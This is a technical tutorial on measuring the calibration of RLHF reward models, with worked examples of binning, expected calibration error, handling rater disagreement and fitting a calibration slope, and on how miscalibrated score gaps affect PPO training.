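# Checking the calibration of reward models, and what miscalibration does to PPO

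## What a reward model's preference probability means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. To train it, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask them to pick the better one, and adjust the network until the responses people picked tend to get higher scores. The reward model then scores a language model's responses in place of those people, so the language model can learn from far more responses than anyone could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

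A reward model's scores rank responses, and the difference between two scores also implies a probability that a person will prefer the first response to the second. Calibration is the match between that probability and the rate at which people choose the first response, which we can check with fresh human labels.

### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers its contractors had written. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Since a ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on these pairs, then trained the language model against the reward model's scores on 31,000 prompts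 without human labels. Later accounts describe a similar process, including a current textbook, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists the same four stages, counting the initial fine-tuning.

The algorithm in the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model in training is the policy, and a frozen copy of its starting point serves as the reference policy. For each prompt the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. From the score the trainer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the policy maximises, on average,

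r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score, and π and π_ref the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the response. The weight β is the KL coefficient, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. A further network estimates how much reward to expect, and the amount by which a response or token does better than expected is its advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so, and it limits how far any single update can move the policy.

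### From scores to probabilities

The link between scores and human choices comes from a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to one prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The preference probability is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function and r(A) − r(B) is the score gap. Training treats each comparison as a yes-or-no classification problem (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The loss on one comparison is the log loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset.

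The gap between two responses' scores is therefore the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scored one. Each extra point in the gap multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7.

| Score gap | Odds | Preference probability | Log loss if the person agrees | Log loss if the person disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
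| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A single score can't be converted to a preference probability, which depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 7 and 6, and two drafts of a poem scores of −2 and −3. Both pairs have a gap of 1 and a preference probability of 73%. Adding 9 to both poem scores would not change that probability, the ranking or the training loss. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences, and the same policy maximises the penalised objective above. Before starting PPO, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that their contractors' own answers averaged zero, which left the preferences unchanged.

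The training data don't determine the constant, because contractors were never asked to compare responses to different prompts, such as the tax answer and the poem. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. The constant matters to anyone who pools responses from many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which cannot change any ranking within a prompt. On the HelpSteer dataset, this made the selected responses less helpful for all six reward models in the main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So the constants of real reward models carry some information about quality. A calibration check on pairs cannot test that information, because the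 constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The gap between two scores has a probabilistic meaning because the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into a preference probability, though how good that probability is has to be measured. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) denies the scores any probabilistic meaning, describing the output of such models as uncalibrated relative scores. That description is fair for a single score but too strong for a gap.

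### Calibration is separate from accuracy

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of calibration, which is that when a predictor outputs 0.4, the event should happen about 40% of the time. Among all the pairs to which a reward model gives a preference probability near 73%, the observed agreement is the share in which the human label matches the response the model favours. The model is calibrated if this share is 73% and observed agreement also matches the predicted probability at every other level. It is overconfident if people agree with it less often than predicted, and underconfident if they agree more often. Because the definition concerns groups of pairs, one label on one pair can show that the model ranked the pair differently from that person, but not that 73% was the wrong probability.

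Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the person chose the response that the reward model scored higher. It depends only on the sign of the score gap, so doubling every score changes neither the rankings nor the accuracy, but it turns a prediction of 73% into one of 88%. If people agree with the reward model on 730 of 1,000 pairs that all have a gap of 1, the original model is calibrated on those pairs. The doubled model is also 73% accurate but is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy would rate the two models equally.

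A reward model can also be calibrated without being accurate. If it gave every response the same score, it would predict 50% for every pair. With the two responses in random order, people would pick the first one half the time, so the predictions would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which response people prefer.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) shows that accuracy and calibration can change separately in trained reward models. Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. On UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from an AI model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model still reached 93% of its best accuracy. Its preference probabilities moved closer to one half, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between predicted and observed shares, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

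Most of this follows from the arithmetic of swapping labels. If people prefer A to B with probability p, then after 30% of the labels are swapped, A wins in the data with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. A true 95% becomes 68%. Any probability above one half stays above one half, so the order of the two responses doesn't change and only the confidence shrinks. Calibration improved with worse labels, which suggests that the reward model trained on clean labels was overconfident. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that the labels are good.

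### How far the log loss guarantees calibration

Training a reward model with log loss should make it roughly calibrated without any special effort. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time. If the model scores A above B by 1, its average log loss on that pair is 0.58. A gap of 2 raises the average to 0.67, because the loss is then 2.13 on each of the 27% of comparisons where people prefer B. A gap of 0 gives 0.69. In general, the average loss is −q·log p − (1−q)·log(1−p), where q is the true share and p is the predicted probability, and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probability minimizes it.

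*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the win probabilities until they align with the human win rates in the dataset. This is the best case, and Błasiok and colleagues warn that minimising a proper loss over a restricted family of models can give a badly calibrated predictor, even when the family contains a perfectly calibrated one.

The amount of data is one obstacle. Most comparisons have only one label, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the gradient widening a pair's gap is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Only opposite choices on similar pairs limit the gap. A large network that can memorise individual pairs avoids this limit and becomes overconfident on new ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their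 pairs into one dataset, each response appeared in several separate updates, and the model overfitted in this way after a single pass. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update greatly improved the log loss on held-out data. Błasiok and colleagues offer a similar explanation for older image classifiers, which fitted small training sets perfectly but were poorly calibrated on other data.

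A Bradley–Terry model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because it requires score gaps to add up and people's preferences may not fit that rule. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, where the true log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, with ε small. The best-fitting scores are 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C. With ε = 0.1, people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C about 52, 52 and 62% of the time, while the fitted model predicts about 48, 57 and 58%. The model reverses the preference between A and B, overestimates the preference for A over C, and underestimates the preference for B over C. Rescaling the scores cannot correct all three errors.

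A reward model's calibration also depends on whose labels it is tested against. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the contractors whose labels were used in training and 69.6% on the others. When a reward model is calibrated, the average probability it gives to the response it favours equals its accuracy. If it were calibrated for the first set of contractors and equally confident on the second, it would be overconfident for the second by nearly three points, even with no fault in its training. Calibration can also change with the responses, because a reward model can match people's choices on the text it learned from but not on other kinds of text, and PPO continually produces new text.

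Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions would lower its expected loss. For example, if halving every score gap reduces the log loss on fresh comparisons, the reward model was overconfident. The multiplier that gives the lowest log loss is the calibration slope.

### Why the size of the scores matters to PPO

This would matter little if developers used reward models only to pick the best of several responses to a prompt, since doubling the scores doesn't change which response scores highest. But PPO also depends on the size of the scores. *RRHF* (2023), which proposes training on rankings instead, notes that PPO optimises the value of the reward, whereas ranking needs only the comparisons. The objective above weighs the score against β times the penalty, so doubling every score shifts the balance just as halving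 β would.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove, for a simplified policy, that training can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly even when the reward model orders every pair correctly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write, and accuracy does not measure how far apart those scores are. Multiplying all scores by c multiplies their variance by c², so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A training pipeline that does the same removes a uniform error of scale that would otherwise affect the policy update.

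In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used the unscaled score as the PPO reward, and conceded that there was "no good reason" for the choice beyond precedent and simplicity. They also explained why calibration should be checked first. When the scores are calibrated, a gain in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new responses, at least for responses like those in the check. A response that scores one point above another should then win 73% of the time. If the score gaps are twice as large as people's choices warrant, it wins 62% of the time, but PPO computes the same update in both cases.

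## Preparing the comparisons and the human labels

The result of a calibration check depends on which pairs go into it and what counts as a human choice. A mistake in either can make a calibrated reward model look badly miscalibrated or hide a real error.

### Holding out whole prompts

The pairs for the check should come from prompts that the reward model never saw in training. When a contractor ranks nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. If a random 10% of pairs were held out, both responses in a held-out pair would almost certainly appear in the training data too. The reward model may have memorised how they rank, which would make its predictions look better than they would on new text. Within the held-out set, one badly scored response affects eight pairs, so 36 pairs from one ranking carry less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts.

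Conversations cause the same problem. In Bai and colleagues' data, crowdworkers chatted with a language model, chose between two responses at each turn and continued from the one they chose. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the text leading up to the last one includes the responses chosen in the earlier ones. All the comparisons from a conversation should therefore go either into training or into the calibration check.

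A calibration check needs more pairs than an accuracy test because it divides them into bins. Bai and colleagues normally kept 5% of their comparisons for testing, but they kept 35% when they studied calibration. Their main dataset has roughly 140,000 comparisons, so the larger share raised the test set from about 7,000 to about 49,000 and left the reward model with about a third less training data.

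Anyone who plans to correct the scores needs a third set of prompts for fitting the correction. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each prediction with the observed agreement in its bin. On the pairs that supplied those agreement rates, the ECE in the same bins falls to zero even for a useless reward model. Fitting only the calibration slope understates the error much less, because it adjusts a single number. But trying ten corrections and reporting the one with the lowest error on the test pairs is also a way of fitting to those pairs.

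### The ordering trap

Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a chosen response followed by a rejected one. If we compute the preference probability in that order, as σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the human always preferred the first response. Observed agreement is then 100% in every bin, including the bin where the reward model gave the chosen response a 27% chance of being preferred.

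In the earlier example, the calibrated reward model gives a score gap of 1 to each of 1,000 pairs, and the human choice matches its ranking in 730 of them.

| How the pairs enter the check | Predicted probability | Number of entries | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored order (chosen first) | 73% | 730 | 100% |
| Stored order (chosen first) | 27% | 270 | 100% |
| Folded to the favoured response | 73% | 1,000 | 73% |
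| Both orders | 73% | 1,000 | 73% |
| Both orders | 27% | 1,000 | 27% |

In the stored order, this perfect model gets an ECE of 0.39. Doubling all its scores would make it overconfident but lower the ECE to 0.32, so the naive check also makes a less calibrated model look better. Shen and colleagues describe a variant that counts a prediction as correct if it is above one half and wrong if it is below, so a model can reach zero error only by ranking every pair correctly with complete certainty.

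One remedy is to fold each pair so that the prediction is always about the response the reward model scores higher. The prediction is then the larger of p and 1 − p, and the outcome is 1 if the person chose that response and 0 otherwise. If the scores are equal, the pair can count as half an agreement. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured calibration this way in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, with ten equal bins between 0 and 1. Folded predictions are never below one half, so in effect only five of those bins can hold pairs.

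Shen and colleagues prefer to enter each pair twice, once as (chosen, rejected) with outcome 1 and once as (rejected, chosen) with outcome 0. The predictions then cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

The two remedies give the same ECE if the bin edges are symmetric around one half. Suppose a folded bin holds n of the N pairs, with mean prediction c and observed agreement a. It adds (n/N)·|a − c| to the ECE. Entering the pairs in both orders produces this bin again, plus a mirror image with mean prediction 1 − c and observed share 1 − a. Each bin has deviation |a − c| and holds n of the 2N entries, so together they add the same amount as the folded bin.

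The equality also requires a bin edge at 50%. With 15 equal bins, the middle one runs from about 47% to 53% and contains both entries of every pair that falls in it. Its mean prediction and observed share are therefore both 50% whatever people chose, and any error on those pairs goes undetected. An even number of equal bins avoids this.

Entering each pair twice does not double the sample, because the second entry follows from the first. In the example, the 73% bin still has only 1,000 human choices, and the 27% bin repeats them. Fitting the calibration slope to all 2,000 rows as if they were independent gives the right slope but a standard error that is too small by a factor of √2. Flipping a coin to decide the order of each pair also avoids the problem, without adding rows, but it splits each folded bin into two smaller ones, which makes the ECE noisier and dependent on the flips.

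The recorded choice can also be the worse response. In Bai and colleagues' red-teaming data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response. Anyone who pools this data with helpfulness comparisons for a calibration check has to reverse those choices first.

### Judges that read both responses at once

A reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the score gap, and the two preference probabilities always add up to 1. Some developers instead give a language model both responses in one prompt and ask which is better. The model's answer can then depend on which response comes first.

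*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures position bias by running every pair in both orders and recording the probability the judge gives each time that the second response is better. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and a larger sum means the judge favours whichever response comes second. If the judge gives response B 80% when B is second, and response A 50% when A is second, the sum is 1.3 and the deviation from 1 is 0.3.

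The deviations were large in small models without special training. When asked for a probability directly, Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 50% of pairs, with an average absolute deviation of 0.35. Google's Gemma-2-9B was consistent on 73%. Training Qwen with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate probabilities raised its consistency to 90% and cut the deviation to 0.10.

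The deviation can also fall without any real improvement. When Qwen's probabilities were taken from its internal scores, dividing those scores by a constant lowered the deviation from 0.34 to 0.20, while consistency stayed at 65%. The division only moved the probabilities closer to one half. Both numbers are therefore worth reporting.

For a calibration check, we can average the two estimates for the same response. In the example, B gets 80% in one order and 100 − 50 = 50% in the other, which averages to 65%. The averaged probabilities for A and B add up to 1, so we can apply either remedy for the ordering trap to the pair. The check then applies only to the averaged judge. If the training pipeline queries the judge once per pair to save money, we should test the single-order probabilities instead. Each order then needs its own query, because 1 − p no longer gives the probability for the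 swapped pair.

### One rater, several raters or a majority

"People agree with the reward model 70% of the time" can mean that one rater labelled each pair and 70% of the labels matched the model's preference. If several raters labelled each pair, it can mean that 70% of all votes matched, or that the majority vote matched on 70% of the pairs. Single labels and pooled votes give the same agreement rate on average, but majority votes usually give a higher one.

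Suppose each rater prefers A to B with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of five prefers A when three, four or all five do:

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

A reward model that gives A a 70% chance is exactly right about individual raters, but against the majority labels it looks underconfident by nearly 14 points. Other probabilities shift in the same direction:

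| Chance that one rater prefers A | Majority of three prefers A | Majority of five prefers A | Factor by which the score gap must grow to match five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 2.2 |

The last column matters for PPO because someone who fits the calibration slope to majority-of-five labels will find a value near 2 and may "correct" the reward model by doubling its scores. In PPO, doubling the scores is equivalent to halving the KL coefficient, and the slope is near 2 only because of how the labels were combined.

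The gap grows with more raters. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested a hypothetical classifier that predicts the exact share of votes for each answer. Although this is the best possible description of the raters, its ECE against the majority answer was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. ChaosNLI consists of deliberately chosen borderline cases, so typical preference data should show a smaller effect.

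In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show what happens when someone acts on such a check. They built a classification problem with three clusters of points, in one of which raters split 70 to 30. Multiplying the classifier's scores by about 1.6, the factor that best fitted the majority labels, cut the ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE against a randomly drawn rater's label from 6.3% to 9.6%. On real photographs with many human labels per image, one classifier was overconfident by both standards, but the best correction divided its scores by 2.0 for majority labels and by 3.2 for individual raters' labels. Neither experiment involved a reward model, though the arithmetic is the same.

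Majority labels are still sometimes the right standard. For example, if a question has a correct answer and raters disagree because some were careless, a vote of five is closer to the truth than a single label. A preference probability learned from individual labels also reflects the carelessness. Baan and colleagues treat most disagreement as real but concede that it is hard to separate from noise. It is safest to test the reward model against the same kind of label it learned from, and to report which kind that was. It is also better to keep individual votes, if available, than to store only the winner, since anyone can compute the majority later.

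Keeping the votes may also help training, but the advantage depends on the problem. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) finds, in a simplified theoretical model, that methods using every label learn faster if their model of the labelling process is correct, while methods using combined labels are slower but more robust.

### What one label per pair can show

One label per pair is enough to estimate the average in a bin, because the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks A equals the share of raters who prefer A. It is also enough to fit a simple correction. In Tao and colleagues' tests, one randomly drawn label per example did as well as the full set of votes, although two of their four datasets used simulated raters.

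A bin average can't show whether the reward model is right about individual pairs. Suppose the model gives every pair in a bin 70%, and people agree with it 70% of the time. Raters might split 70 to 30 on each pair, or they might all agree with the model on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The reward model is calibrated in both cases, and one label per pair can't distinguish them. In the second case, though, its score gaps are too small for the clear pairs and too large for the evenly split ones.

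A second label on each pair can distinguish the cases. If all the pairs are divided, two raters will agree with each other on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them, compared with 70% in the mixed bin. The majority of five raters will agree with the reward model on 84% of the divided pairs, but on only 70% of the pairs in the mixed bin. The distortion from using majority labels therefore depends on how disagreement is spread over the pairs, and a fixed conversion such as the table above cannot undo it.

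Baan and colleagues found that a bin average can hide how far individual predictions are from the raters' vote shares. Rescaling their trained model's scores cut its ECE against majority labels from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer predictions matched the vote shares almost exactly.

Measuring the error on individual pairs requires several labels for each, and even then the raw figure is too high. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the fraction of all annotators who prefer one response, and also discusses the error in estimating this fraction from a few raters. If the true fraction is p and n raters vote, using their share as the target adds p(1 − p)/n to the average squared error. With p = 0.7 and three raters, even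 a perfect prediction would have an average squared error of 0.07. With two or more votes, we can subtract an estimate of this excess, s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share. This estimate is correct on average, but it can't be computed from a single vote because the formula divides by zero.

With a fixed number of labels, spreading them over more pairs estimates the bin average at least as precisely as collecting several per pair. In the mixed bin above, 1,000 pairs with one label each give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, while 200 pairs with five labels each give 2.1. A sensible design uses single labels for most pairs and several labels for a smaller random sample. Baan and colleagues likewise recommend collecting several labels for at least a small test set.

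Recording who gave each label also helps. Halpern and colleagues note that without identities, infinitely many combinations of individual preferences could have produced the same percentages. If 70% of raters prefer the shorter answer on each of two pairs, they may or may not be the same people. Without names or codes, nobody can check whether the reward model is calibrated for a particular group of raters.

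### Ties, weak preferences and the choice of raters

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow ties, so many datasets leave them out. Shen and colleagues removed them from a set of votes on chatbot responses. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 60 prefer the response with the higher score, 20 prefer the other and 20 call it a tie. Without the ties, observed agreement is 75%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each response, agreement is 70%, which we would also expect if the undecided raters had to choose and split evenly. Both figures are valid, but a reward model calibrated to one will be off by five percentage points on the other.

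Discarding weak preferences has a similar effect. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, and kept only comparisons marked stronger than the weakest option on the scale. They then weighted those comparisons equally, regardless of strength. For example, suppose people agree with the reward model on 70 of 100 pairs. If 40 of the 100 preferences are weak, and 22 of those agree with the model, discarding the weak ones leaves 48 agreements in 60 pairs, which raises the agreement rate from 70% to 80%.

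A reward model trained and tested on the filtered pairs could predict 80% and pass the check, while being overconfident by ten points on all 100 pairs. These numbers are invented, and Bai and colleagues do not report how many comparisons they dropped. The overconfidence matters for PPO because a policy's responses to the same prompt are often close in quality, and a filter on preference strength removes such pairs. The remedy is to leave the test pairs unfiltered, or at least to report agreement with and without the weak preferences.

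Every later measurement depends on the choice of raters. Bai and colleagues got some 80% of their data from about 20 crowdworkers. They decided whom to keep by reading the workers' side of the conversations, assuming that people who write well also judge well, and did not select for agreement on the labels. When they later compared labels on about 320 test comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 76% for an earlier summarisation dataset and 73% among the contractors used by Ouyang and colleagues.

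The agreement rate between people limits how confident a calibrated reward model can be. If researchers and crowdworkers choose independently, and each favours one response with the same probability p on every pair, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.63 when p is about 0.75. No reward model could be right on more than about 75% of those pairs, and a mix of clear and even pairs with the same agreement rate would give a lower ceiling. Since a calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, a model that averaged 85% confidence on these pairs would be overconfident. With 320 comparisons, the agreement rate could easily be five points off, which puts the ceiling between 70 and 80%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

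The assumption of equal probabilities may fail too, because researchers and crowdworkers may want different things from a response. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, and a reward model calibrated to their choices would correctly predict that preference.

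## Binning the pairs and measuring the deviation

Once the held-out pairs are labelled and folded, we group them by preference probability and compare the average prediction in each group with the observed agreement. This takes a few lines of code. It is harder to tell a real deviation from the chance variation in any finite set of labels.

### The procedure

1. Score both responses in every pair with the finished reward model, before any rescaling or clipping that the PPO code applies.
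2. Subtract one score from the other to get the score gap.
3. Convert the gap to a preference probability with the logistic function.
4. Fold the pair and record whether the person chose the response the reward model favours.
5. Sort the pairs into bins by prediction.
6. Average the predictions and the human choices in each bin.
7. Plot observed agreement against mean prediction, with one point per bin.
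8. Attach an interval to each point.

```
for each held-out pair (prompt x, responses A and B, human choice h):
    gap   = r(x, A) - r(x, B)
    conf  = sigmoid(|gap|)            # folded, so never below 0.5
    agree = 1 if h is the higher-scored response, else 0
            (0.5 if the two scores are equal)

assign each pair to a bin by conf     # or by |gap|

for each bin b:
    n[b]    = number of pairs
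    pred[b] = mean of conf
    obs[b]  = mean of agree
    se[b]   = sqrt(obs[b] * (1 - obs[b]) / n[b])

ECE = sum over b of (n[b] / N) * |obs[b] - pred[b]|
plot obs[b] ± 2 * se[b] against pred[b], with n[b] beside each point
```

Step 6 averages the probabilities, not the gaps. Two pairs with gaps of 0 and 6 have preference probabilities of 50% and 99.8%, which average 75%. Their average gap is 3, which would convert to 95%.

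Step 4 is easy to get wrong. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward model's confidence as the logistic function of the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Taken literally, that formula falls into the ordering trap, though the paper's code may well fold the pairs.

Statisticians call the plot in step 7 a reliability diagram. The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model fall below it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many examples each bin contains, so it helps to print the counts. The paper summarises the diagram with the ECE, the sum in the last lines of the pseudocode, and defines a maximum calibration error, the largest deviation in any bin. A single small bin can determine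 the maximum by chance.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of their day were overconfident. A few years later, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. A network's size or date is therefore no substitute for measuring its calibration.

Two standard errors on either side of a point give roughly a 95% interval, but this formula is unreliable near 100%. If people agree with the reward model on all 50 pairs, the standard error is zero, even though 50 labels aren't enough to establish the agreement rate exactly. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, is 93% to 100% in that case.

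### Where to put the bin edges

Equal-width bins over the folded range usually cover 50 to 60%, 60 to 70%, and so on up to 100%. The edges are the same for every reward model, so two diagrams are easy to compare. But the number of pairs can differ greatly between bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that the predictions of modern classifiers often fall mostly in the last few bins, which then have nearly all the weight in the ECE.

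Equal-count bins each hold the same number of pairs, so the labels are spread evenly over the points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared the two schemes in simulations modelled on image classifiers, where they knew the true calibration error. Equal-count bins gave the more accurate estimate with every binned method they tried. But the bin edges differ from one reward model to the next, and the top bin may span 85% to 99.9%.

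Neither scheme shows large score gaps well if the bins are defined by probability. A prediction of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2, so the 90–100% bin contains every gap from 2.2 upwards. If a reward model gives some pairs a gap of 6, people should disagree with it on about one in 400 of them. If they disagree on one in 20, the gap should have been 3. The predicted probability is off by less than five percentage points, which hardly affects the ECE, but the gap PPO uses is twice as large as it should be.

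Binning by gap makes this error visible. Edges at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, split the top probability bin into several parts. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the difference in scores, with the logistic curve showing perfect calibration. Converting the observed agreement into log odds also helps, because a calibrated model then follows a straight line with slope 1, while doubled scores give a slope of one half. For a check meant to inform PPO, we would bin by gap and keep the probability bins for comparison with published ECEs.

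Finer bins hide less calibration error, but each contains fewer labels. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can understate calibration error but never overstate it, because overconfidence in one part of a bin can cancel underconfidence in another. They measured an image classifier on 25,000 test images, more than most preference test sets contain. With 15 bins, the measured calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice as high.

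A bin with a true agreement rate p needs p(1 − p)/s² labels to estimate that rate with a standard error of s. For a standard error of 0.03 at 80% agreement, that is 0.16/0.0009, or about 180 labels. Halving the standard error takes four times as many, about 710. With at least 180 labels in each bin, 2,000 pairs can fill at most 11 bins, so five to ten is a reasonable choice.

At 95% agreement the same formula gives only 53 labels, but this is misleading for PPO because near 100%, a small change in the probability corresponds to a large change in the gap. The standard error of the observed log odds is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which is 0.19 for 180 labels at 80% and 0.63 for 53 labels at 95%. Measuring the gap equally well in both bins takes about 600 labels in the upper one. Few test sets have that many, so the largest scores are usually the least well checked.

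### A worked example with 2,000 pairs

Suppose we check a reward model on 2,000 pairs, each from a separate prompt, in five equal-width bins.

| Pairs | Mean prediction | Observed agreement | Deviation | Standard error | Deviation in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 53% | 2 points | 2.2 points | 0.9 |
| 450 | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 |
| 400 | 75% | 66% | 9 points | 2.4 points | 3.8 |
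| 350 | 85% | 73% | 12 points | 2.4 points | 5.1 |
| 300 | 95% | 82% | 13 points | 2.2 points | 5.9 |

The ECE is

(500 · 0.02 + 450 · 0.05 + 400 · 0.09 + 350 · 0.12 + 300 · 0.13) / 2,000 = 0.075.

The top bin's deviation is about six standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. The bottom bin's two-point deviation is less than one standard error, so it isn't evidence of miscalibration. These standard errors use the observed agreement, but a test of whether the model could be calibrated should use the predicted probability. That lowers the top bin's standard error to 1.3 points, a tenth of its 13-point deviation.

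The ECE has no sign, so an underconfident model could also score 0.075. Comparing the average prediction with the overall accuracy shows the direction of the error. Here the average prediction is 72.5% and the accuracy is 65.0%, so the model is overconfident. The difference equals the ECE because all five bins deviate in the same direction. If some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, the ECE would be larger than the difference.

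### The calibration slope

The calibration slope is the multiplier a for which σ(a · gap) has the lowest log loss on the human choices. To find it, we run a logistic regression of agreement on the absolute gap, without a constant term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training itself as logistic regression on score differences, and fitting the slope repeats that regression on new labels with a single free coefficient. At the best value of a, the errors weighted by gap cancel:

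Σ |gap| · (agree − σ(a · |gap|)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs.

The example doesn't include the individual gaps, but the bin averages are enough for an approximation. Predictions of 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95% correspond to gaps of 0.20, 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. With these gaps, the equation gives a slope of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.04. The reward model treats a gap of 2 as an 88% preference, but it should count as a gap of 1.1, or a 75% preference.

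A single multiplier describes this model well. Multiplying every gap by 0.55 turns the five predictions into 53, 58, 65, 72 and 83%, each within one standard error of the observed agreement. In real data the points may curve away from a line, and the slope is then only an average. A model that is overconfident at small gaps and underconfident at large ones can have a slope of 1, so the slope should be read together with the reliability diagram.

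Large gaps also influence the slope more than small ones. A pair contributes information in proportion to gap² · p(1 − p), where p is the rescaled probability. In the example, the 300 pairs in the top bin supply about half the information, and the 500 in the bottom bin supply less than 1%. If a few pairs have extreme gaps, it is sensible to fit the slope with and without them.

Guo and colleagues describe a more general method called Platt scaling, which fits σ(a·z + b) to a classifier's raw output z. For a reward model, b must be zero, because swapping the two responses has to turn a probability p into 1 − p. With b fixed at zero, a is the calibration slope, and its reciprocal is the temperature in temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibration.

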